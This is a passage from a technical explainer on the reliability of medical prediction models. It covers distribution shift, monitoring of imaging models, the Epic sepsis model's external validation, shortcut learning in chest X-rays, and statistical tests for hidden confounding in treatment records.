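One of their methods looks for new patients on whom the rules that fit the training data could disagree. Suppose the true rule is that everyone above some level of a blood test has the disease, and the training data narrow the cut-off to between 4.9 and 5.1. All the rules that fit the data agree about a patient at 7, but they can disagree about one at 5.0. If only 1% of the new patients fall between 4.9 and 5.1, any rule that fits the training data is wrong for at most 1% of the new patients, and the algorithm can accept. If the new patients were much sicker on average, a two-sample test would detect the difference, even though the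 rule might be just as accurate for them.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to individual predictions. Its algorithm guarantees a prediction only if all the rules in the class that fit the training data agree on it. It guarantees the prediction for the patient at 7 but not for the patient at 5.0. The guarantee still holds if the population changes, as long as the true rule is in the class and stays the same.

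For more complex rules, Klivans and colleagues use moment matching. The algorithm calculates moments of the new patients' findings (averages, spreads and higher-order combinations) and rejects if any is too far from its value in the training distribution. If they are all close, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses that to predict. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between the two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is about the same for both populations.

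This avoids testing for every possible difference between the populations, which can require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of findings. But the guarantees rely on training data with a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, which hospital records rarely have. Klivans and colleagues also prove that the computing time needed for such guarantees must grow exponentially with the number of findings for rules in which an additional risk factor can never turn a positive prediction negative, a natural assumption in medicine.

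### The assumption about labels

The marker example violates the assumption that one rule gives the correct label everywhere. For such cases, Klivans and colleagues use a weaker guarantee based on the single rule that does best on both populations together:

λ = the smallest value, over all rules f in the class, of (error of f on training patients + error of f on new patients)

An accepted rule then has an error of at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

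The rule "a positive marker means disease" is wrong for 4% of patients at the first hospital and 12% at the second, which adds up to 16%. The rule "nobody has the disease" is wrong for 16% and 8%, which adds up to 24%. So λ is the lower total, 16%, and the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. The algorithm still has to accept with high probability, because completeness requires this when the findings at the two hospitals match. It also cannot show the hospital that λ is large, because calculating λ requires diagnoses from the second hospital.

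Early work on this kind of learning dealt only with yes-or-no answers. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend it to neural networks that predict a number, such as a blood pressure or a length of stay. Their algorithms cover networks with any fixed number of layers, provided that a small change in a neuron's input cannot cause an abrupt jump in its output. If the algorithm accepts, then with high probability:

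error on new patients ≤ lowest possible error on training patients + λ + ε

Error here is the square root of the average squared mistake. The algorithm requires only that extreme values in the training data be sufficiently rare, while earlier algorithms also needed data that did not bunch together too tightly. Computing time grows at a manageable rate for some simple networks with one hidden layer, under a somewhat stronger condition on the data, but it can grow very steeply for deeper networks.

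The problem of the labels remains, because λ is still part of the bound. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the algorithm also needs some limit on how extreme the new patients' outcomes can be. The method cannot check a network that a hospital already owns, because it trains its own predictor using a form of polynomial regression.

### Monitoring medical images

Hospitals can already run two-sample tests, and the main practical question is how many patients the tests require. Koch and colleagues simulated shifts in their retinal photographs by drawing the new sample from a single subgroup. The best method trained a network to tell old images from new. It detected every shift to patients with other eye diseases, or to lower-quality images, with 1,000 images from each population, half of which were used to train the network. When the new images were too poor to interpret, 150 from each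 population were enough.

A change in the proportion of women was much harder to detect, because doctors cannot see a person's sex in a retinal photograph. Even with 30,000 training images from each population, the test detected a shift from 60% to 100% women only 79% of the time. The tests were better at detecting a shift towards a small ethnic group than towards Latin American patients, who already made up most of the data. These were extreme changes, and weaker ones were harder to detect.

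Kore and colleagues studied a natural change, the arrival of COVID-19, by comparing samples of 500 images from different months in a set of 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change after a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. This is limited evidence of safety, because the average can hide changes in individual findings. A change in how radiologists wrote could also have distorted the labels, which software extracted from their reports.

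In further experiments, Kore and colleagues compared samples of 4,000 images, replacing part of the new sample with images from one kind of patient. Replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. For men, it took 40%, and samples of 500 images never triggered an alarm. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Kore and colleagues could not explain why some groups were easier to detect, and warned that monitoring might protect some patients better than others.

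An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model has become worse. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. A change in the make of X-ray machine triggered an alarm, and the model's accuracy also fell. The COVID-19 alarm at Trillium came with no measured drop in accuracy.

Badea and colleagues created changes that could not affect the predictions at all. With h for a network's features and z for its outputs, the last layer is:

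z = Wh + b

If a change δ to the features h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and the outputs stay the same. The two chest X-ray networks tested had 1,024 features, which could change in 1,019 independent directions without affecting the five outputs studied. In six trials of such changes, a test on the features raised an alarm every time, while a test on the outputs never did.

They also altered X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. The test on features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much less accurate the probabilities became. Neither measure based on features did better than assuming every alteration caused the average amount of harm. But when harm was measured by how much worse the ranking of patients became, a measure based on features did best.

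The changes were artificial, and neither network had reached the accuracy standard that Badea and colleagues set in advance. The results support monitoring a model's outputs as well as its inputs, but in the marker example the average predicted probability would not change.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. A 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the alert threshold examined. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the poor performance to the labels, because Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

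Later tests showed that Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Among nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

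The second version of Epic's sepsis tool, released in 2022, uses a more flexible type of model and adjusts it to each hospital's records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the systems, they chose a cutoff score for each that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
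|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. Local data may have helped, but Epic had also changed the type of model and responded to criticism of its choice of inputs and labels. No site used the new model without local adjustment, so the study does not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from local data.

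The differences between sites remain large even after local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower the share caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may have recognised many of these cases on arrival.

Clinicians at the four systems could see the alerts, so the model may have influenced the orders for cultures and antibiotics that defined sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the second version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They trained it on about 250,000 local visits from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. They found no decline in performance over those months, but less than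 half a year is a short time to look for one.

The model's AUROC depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 under the definition used for training, 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting rules, and 0.85 under one meant for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The patients and the model's scores were identical under all three definitions, so a two-sample test on either would have found no difference.

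## Recognising that a model relies on a misleading correlation

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the trapped air. A model trained on such X-rays can score well by detecting the drain. The drain is a shortcut because it has no stable link to the disease. It appears only after a doctor has found and treated the pneumothorax, so a model that relies on it will tend to miss the patients who still need treatment.

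A shortcut can mislead a model on ordinary cases. An X-ray without a drain resembles thousands in the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that machine-learning papers sometimes call shortcuts "confounders". They differ from hidden confounding, however, because a shortcut is in the model's input, where someone could in principle find it, whereas the cause of hidden confounding is missing from the records.

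### Why held-out tests reward shortcuts

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two institutions together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone.

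The combined score was higher because the network could also gain from telling the institutions apart. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that uses only the institution has an AUROC equal to the average of these shares:

AUROC = (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which ignored the images completely, and it scored 0.861.

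A separate network identified the source institution for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but the network could identify the institution without them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty.

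To test the effect of the unequal pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five data sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Only the rates differed between the sets. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on held-out X-rays from the same set and on X-rays from Indiana University.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on held-out X-rays | AUROC in Indiana |
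|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

A developer who chose the network with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Combining hospitals also had a benefit, as the original network trained on both institutions scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for one trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at NIH.

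Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

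### Why the model stays confident

A shortcut is real evidence in the data that contain it, so it raises a model's confidence for the same reason that a sign of disease does. If the signs in the lungs are equally informative at both institutions, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of pneumonia = rate / (1 − rate) × strength of the evidence in the lungs

Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. In the data set where 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 52% risk of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 1% risk at the NIH. Both figures are correct for those data, so a network that learned them would be well calibrated on held-out X-rays from the same data set. At a third hospital whose images resemble Mount Sinai's but where only 1% of patients have pneumonia, the network would still predict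 a 52% risk for a patient with the shadow, although the true risk would be about 9%.

The journal version of the study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shows how badly calibration can transfer. A calibration slope of 1 means actual risk rises in step with predicted risk. The slope was 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai made predictions for NIH, and 10.4 when one trained at NIH made predictions for Mount Sinai. Much of this may reflect the sites' different pneumonia rates, which would worsen calibration even if the networks used no shortcut.

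### Markings on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The groups had often taken all their infected patients from one source and all their uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They drew positive cases from 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative cases from NIH's collection of 112,120. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

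DeGrave and colleagues had expected data from a single region to be safer. They trained more networks on the Valencian X-rays, whose negative cases came from one hospital and positive cases from several. These networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other data set. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted Valencian X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

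To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters marking left and right, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 into 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

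This is one pair of images, but it shows how completely an irrelevant mark can control a network's confidence. In the earlier tests on skin photographs, a ruler could also raise a network's confidence.

### Good averages that hide a failing subgroup

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) made chest drains a well-known example of a misleading correlation. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH collection and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

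Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subgroups that can affect a model's performance. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so a model that found 95% of those cases and only half of the others would still find 86% overall. The patients without drains matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

A shortcut can also affect groups that seem unrelated to it. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of a difference in pneumothorax detection between men and women to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

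But poor performance on a subgroup doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures are hard to see, and both kinds were fairly rare in the data, which may be enough to explain the lower detection rates.

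### Why the data do not settle which rule the model learned

Suppose that every infected patient in a data set has a shadow on the lungs and a square marker on the X-ray, and that every uninfected patient has clear lungs and a round marker. One possible rule uses the shadow and another uses the marker. Both are right about every training case and every held-out case from the same source. They disagree about a patient with a shadow and a round marker, but the data contain no such patient. For two rules h₁ and h₂:

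h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every case x in the data, but h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some cases in use

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. More patients from the same source would not help, because they would fit both rules too. What a network learns then depends on which rule is easier to learn and on chance events in training, such as its random starting values. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that one published set of instructions could produce "a whole range of models" because of this randomness. His team therefore created and audited hundreds of them.

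In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained more than 100 networks on the same set of X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, varying how much information about race the networks retained. Some were as accurate overall as the standard network, but their error rates differed less between Black and White patients, so overall accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer them.

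A system could look for underspecification by training several networks and checking where they disagree. This would work only if the networks learned different rules. If the marker is much easier to learn than the shadow, the networks may all learn the marker and agree on the wrong answer.

### Methods for finding a shortcut

The available methods need a person either to name the suspected cue or to interpret the results.

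| Method | What it must be given | Does a person have to name the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Diagnosed patients from a new hospital | No, but a poor result does not identify the cue |
| Comparing results within and across hospitals | Diagnosed patients from several hospitals, and a record of where each came from | The hospital is itself the suspect |
| Subgroup testing | Labels for the subgroup in the test data | Yes |
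| Attribution maps | Usually access to the inside of the model | No, but a person must judge what the maps highlight |
| Altered images | A way to change one feature and leave the rest alone | Yes |
| Shortcut testing | Labels for an attribute such as age, and the means to train many models | Yes |
| Clustering | Test images, and diagnoses to measure errors | No, but a person must work out what a group has in common |

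External validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at hospitals that had supplied no training data. If men were more often infected at both the old and new hospitals, a network could use sex to score well at each. A network could also rely on chest drains at a new hospital, because they are a sign of a treated pneumothorax almost anywhere. A good external result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a network isn't using a shortcut, though a bad result is still a useful warning.

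Comparing hospitals is easier when the training data already come from several. The gap between the combined score of 0.931 and the separate hospital scores of 0.805 and 0.733 would have been visible without any data from Indiana. A program could make this comparison automatically. The comparison would be impossible with the first COVID-19 data set, because each source contained only one kind of patient, which left no groups within a source for a model to tell apart.

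Attribution maps work best when a cue is in an obviously wrong place. They are less useful when most of the image indicates its origin, as with the NIH X-rays, because the map may then highlight the lungs only because they too indicate that origin. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) examines cues that people cannot see. Networks can, for example, predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

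Altering an image gives more direct evidence, because any change in the prediction must come from the alteration. *RoentMod* (2025) artificially alters chest X-rays to test how a model responds to diseases other than the one it is meant to detect. Many publicly available models used an unrelated disease as a shortcut for the intended one. Adding altered images to the training data removed this shortcut, but the method depends on the alterations being realistic and on someone choosing what to alter.

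Another approach tests the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the property is a possible shortcut. The paper found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three data sets curated by medical professionals. The test would miss any property outside the chosen list.

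### Shortcut testing

A model can contain information about an attribute without using it to make a diagnosis. Brown and colleagues trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs and then used its features to estimate the patients' ages. The estimates were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to estimate age. The first network had therefore learned something about age, but this did not show whether age affected its diagnoses.

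Shortcut testing varies how much information about age a network contains and checks whether networks with more of it also have more unequal error rates across age groups. Brown and colleagues trained networks to predict fluid and age together, and varied whether training encouraged or discouraged learning information about age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

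In the original data, the correlation between the two was weak, at 0.22. To test the method on a shortcut of known origin, the researchers then removed cases until patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than the others, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model that was less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Acne patients in the data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so the model might have been using age as a shortcut. But changing how much information about age the model encoded had no significant effect on the inequality (p = 0.07), and they conclude that the cause does not appear to be a shortcut. The test could still have missed a weak effect.

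They define a shortcut more narrowly than usual. An attribute counts only if using it makes errors less equal without considerably improving accuracy, because an attribute such as age can be a genuine risk factor. The test also requires that attribute to be labelled, and a test for age could have missed the chest drains.

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combine more than 20 detection methods in one program. Its basic criterion is:

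I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here E stands for the model's features, A for the suspected attribute and Y for the diagnosis. The expression means that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the features still contain information about the attribute. Cajas and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts of different strengths in synthetic data and ran 12 of the methods. Eight flagged a strong shortcut, but three of those also flagged data that contained no shortcut. The other five detected the strong shortcut without raising that false alarm.

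Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods flagged. Brown and colleagues also showed that features can contain information about an attribute that has little effect on a model's errors, so an alarm still has to be followed by a test of how the model uses that information.

### Searching without a suspect

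An automatic search can find features that predict the diagnosis, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge which are misleading. A doctor knows that being female is a genuine risk factor for breast cancer, and that patients get a chest drain after a pneumothorax is diagnosed.

Some searches for misleading correlations are easy to automate and worth running. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports that the developers of a model for eye disease checked where their images had come from. All the images of diabetic retinopathy were 1,024 pixels wide, and the images of the six other classes were 512. Width alone correctly classified 11,221 of 11,223 images as diabetic retinopathy or not. A program could test every field in a file header this way. Resizing the images would remove the difference in width but might leave a difference in sharpness.

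A program can also remove the part of the input that ought to matter and measure how well a model does without it. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites tests of this kind on medical multiple-choice questions with images, where models kept most of their accuracy when given only the text. Someone has to specify which part of the input ought to matter, but can do so without guessing what the shortcut is.

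Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried clustering, which groups images by similarity. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's features and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person looking through the images might well have noticed them. On limb X-rays, the same method failed to separate cases with metal implants or cases with worn joints, so it recovered one of the three subgroups the researchers already knew about. Three subgroups are too few to give a general success rate, and clustering may work better now than it did in 2019.

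Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), of the imaging company AZmed, argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that a network's features can hide the differences that cause it to fail, because training encourages the network to ignore irrelevant variation. They grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail rather than by the network's features. Accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much.

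This is a promising way to find images on which a model is unreliable, but it measures how unevenly the errors are spread, and the images in a group with many errors may not share a shortcut. The model sometimes did much worse on images with unusual profiles than on the rest, and sometimes did better. A hospital would therefore need diagnoses to find out which groups the model did badly on, and a person to work out why.

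*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several shortcuts in the same data set and maps where each one lies. On a large public set of chest X-rays, the regions that contributed to shortcuts were mostly outside the lungs, while those that contributed to the diagnosis generally overlapped with the lungs. A radiologist could immediately dismiss a cue in the corner of an image, but a drain can cross the lung, so its position alone would not identify it as a shortcut.

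## Recognising hidden confounding in records of treatment

Searching a model's inputs can expose a shortcut but not hidden confounding, because nobody recorded the factor that causes it. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Doctors gave 500 of them a drug, and 30% of those patients died, compared with 20% of the other 500. A program that compared only these death rates would advise against the drug. Whether that advice is right depends on how the doctors chose whom to treat.

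### Two worlds with the same records

In world A, the doctors' choices had nothing to do with how ill the patients were, and the drug raises mortality by 10 percentage points. In world B, the doctors gave the drug mainly to severely ill patients, but nobody recorded severity:

| Patients in world B | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 60 | 60% |
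| Mild, treated | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

World B has the same records as world A, with 150 deaths among the 500 treated patients and 100 among the 500 untreated ones. But in world B the drug lowers average mortality by 12.5 percentage points, since 225 of the 1,000 patients would die if all took it and 350 would die if none did. In world A, 300 would die if all took it and 200 would die if none did.

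The records are the same in both worlds, so no program can use them to tell the worlds apart. A program that doesn't use random numbers must give the same answer in both. One that does must have the same chance q, in both worlds, of answering that the drug is harmful. Its chance of being wrong is 1 − q in world A, where the drug is harmful, and q in world B, where it isn't. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the program is wrong at least half the time.

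More patients would not help. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's apparent effect runs from 4.7 to 15.3 extra deaths per 100 patients. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, it narrows to between 9.5 and 10.5. A system that measured its epistemic uncertainty by the width of this interval would become more certain as the data grew, even in world B, where its answer would be wrong. Recording age or blood pressure would help only if it captured the difference in severity, because the same problem can arise among patients who look alike on every recorded feature.

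*When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (Liu and Xie, 2025) explains the general reason, which is that each patient reveals the outcome of only one treatment. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients could have died on the drug, so giving it to everyone could have led to between 150 and 650 deaths. By the same reasoning, giving it to nobody could have led to between 100 and 600. Without further assumptions, the drug's effect could therefore be anything from 45 percentage points lower mortality to 55 points higher. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

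### What a program can check about positivity

Positivity is easier to check because it concerns which patients received which treatment, and the records show that. A program can estimate P(T = t | X), the share of each kind of patient who received each treatment, and look for shares close to zero. If none of 200 patients aged over 90 with kidney failure received the drug, the records contain no direct evidence about its effect on that group. The program can then leave the group out of the treatment comparison.

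The check covers only recorded features. Suppose the doctors in world B had treated every severe patient and no mild ones. The records would still show that half of the patients received the drug, so the check would pass, even though severity alone decided who received it. In world B as first described, positivity holds even for severity, since doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The check would pass there too, and the program's advice would still be harmful.

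Recording more about each patient leaves fewer confounders hidden, but it also divides the patients into smaller groups. Some of those groups will contain nobody who received one of the treatments, which violates the positivity assumption.

### Comparing the records with a randomised trial

The original records alone cannot expose hidden confounding. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance, so severity cannot influence who gets it. In world A, a large trial would show that the drug raises mortality by about 10 points, as the records suggest. In world B, it would show that the drug lowers mortality by about 12.5 points, which would reveal the confounding.

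Liu and Xie turn this comparison into a statistical test. The program estimates the average treatment effect twice, once from the trial and once from the records, adjusting the second estimate for recorded features. It then draws many random samples with replacement from each data set and recalculates the difference between the two estimates each time:

difference = effect estimated from records − effect estimated from trial

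If the middle 95% of these differences does not include zero, the program rejects the assumption that there is no hidden confounding.

The test assumes that the treatment has the same average effect on the trial patients as on the patients in the records. Trials often exclude people who are very old or have several illnesses, so the two estimates can differ even without hidden confounding. The recorded features must also cover the same range in both data sets.

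Liu and Xie first checked for false alarms in simulated data, using trials of 100 people and records of 2,000. When there was no confounding, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 5.0% to 5.3% of runs. They then used a real, non-medical trial in which Tennessee schools randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They kept 200 pupils as the trial and selected from the rest in a way that made school location distort the comparison. Small classes raised test scores by about 25 points in the trial. The selected records gave an estimate of about 30 points when the program had each school's location and 41 when it did not. The test detected a significant difference between the trial and the records only when location was hidden.

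The experiment shows that the test can find a large distortion that the researchers created, but it is weaker evidence that the test can find the smaller, messier distortions in hospital records.

Liu and Xie say that a non-significant result suggests the assumption may hold, but that conclusion is too strong when the trial is small. If the hospital in world B compared its 1,000 records with a trial of 100 patients, the test would have only about a two in three chance of detecting the confounding, even though the records show the effect in the wrong direction. Liu and Xie also find, for a simple linear model, that confounding is not necessarily easier to detect when the hidden factor has a stronger influence on the outcome. The stronger influence also makes outcomes vary more, so the trial's estimate is less precise. Confounding is easier to detect when the trial is larger or the hidden factor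 is more strongly linked to treatment.

A pass can be misleading even in a large trial, because the test compares averages. If the records make a drug look 5 points too harmful for men and 5 points too beneficial for women, and the numbers of men and women are equal, the errors cancel out. Testing men and women separately would reveal this problem, but a trial has too few patients to test every subgroup.

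### Comparing several hospitals

Many treatments have no suitable trial. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) proposes a test that needs only records from several hospitals. The test assumes that how hospitals choose treatments and how their patients respond vary independently from one hospital to another. A hidden factor that influences both can make them appear linked.

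Suppose three hospitals have the death rates of world B and treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, but differ in how many severe patients they have. Severity is still unrecorded:

| Severe patients (unrecorded) | Patients treated | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 68% | 33.5% | 35.0% |

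The hospitals that treat more patients also have higher death rates in both groups. If treatment rates differed only because of local habits, we would have no reason to expect this pattern. Three hospitals are too few to rule out coincidence, but the same pattern across dozens would be strong evidence.

The test works in two stages. For each hospital s, the program first fits one model of the treatment and one of the outcome:

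treatment = ω_s × (patient's features)

outcome = γ_s × (patient's features and treatment)

ω_s and γ_s are lists of weights, and the features can include squares or other transformations. In the second stage, the program measures how strongly the two lists vary together across hospitals. To estimate how strongly they would vary together by chance, it resamples the patients 1,000 times, refits the models and randomly pairs the treatment weights of one hospital with the outcome weights of another. It raises an alarm if the real association exceeds 95% of those in the shuffled data.

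Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, in a linear model where the hidden factor has a bell-shaped distribution, confounding produces a detectable link if the hospitals differ either in how they choose treatments or in the average level of the hidden factor. If every hospital had the same mix of patients and the same treatment habits as world B, there would be no link to detect, however many hospitals took part.

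In simulations, adding hospitals improved detection faster than adding patients at each one. Karlsson and Krijthe also used American records of twin births from 1989 to 1991, treating each state as a separate source of data. They kept the families' real characteristics but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew which five factors caused confounding. When they hid some of the five, their test detected the confounding more often than two earlier tests. When the test had data on all five, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

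One earlier test checks whether patients with the same recorded features and treatment fare equally well at every hospital. It did best when there were few hospitals, but it raised many false alarms when outcomes differed between hospitals for reasons other than confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe's test allows for such differences, which is an advantage in medicine because hospitals often differ in their staff, equipment and patients.

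An alarm from the new test does not prove hidden confounding either. Hospitals with high death rates might respond by treating everyone more aggressively, which would link treatment to outcomes even if no hidden factor affected the choice of treatment for individual patients. False alarms also became more common when the program fitted straight lines to curved relationships. More flexible models avoided this but needed more patients to detect real confounding.

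The results are encouraging, but the researchers created the confounding in every experiment and gave the program a suitable form of model in the main ones. In real records, neither the confounding nor a suitable form of model is known in advance. If the test detects no hidden confounding, there may be none, the hospitals may be too similar or too few, or there may be too little data to detect it.

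### Outcomes the treatment cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected hidden factor might. If the treated and untreated groups still differ on it after the program has adjusted for recorded features, the groups differ in something other than the treatment. Liu and Xie, who call these outcomes pseudo-outcomes, trace such tests to the 1980s.

Suppose the hospital finds an old list showing which of its 1,000 patients had been admitted the year before. A drug given this year cannot have affected those admissions. In world B, suppose half of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones had been admitted. The program would then find previous admissions among 42% of treated patients and 18% of untreated ones. In world A, the two groups should have similar rates, so the program could use the list to tell the two worlds apart, which it could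 not do with the original records alone.

The test depends on choosing a suitable outcome. If severe illness had come on suddenly, previous admissions might be equally common in both groups, and the test would miss the confounding. The test could also falsely suggest confounding if treated patients lived closer to the hospital and so had been admitted more often, although distance had no effect on whether they died. A program can compare any number of outcomes, but someone has to know which ones the drug could not have changed and which are likely to share the hidden cause.

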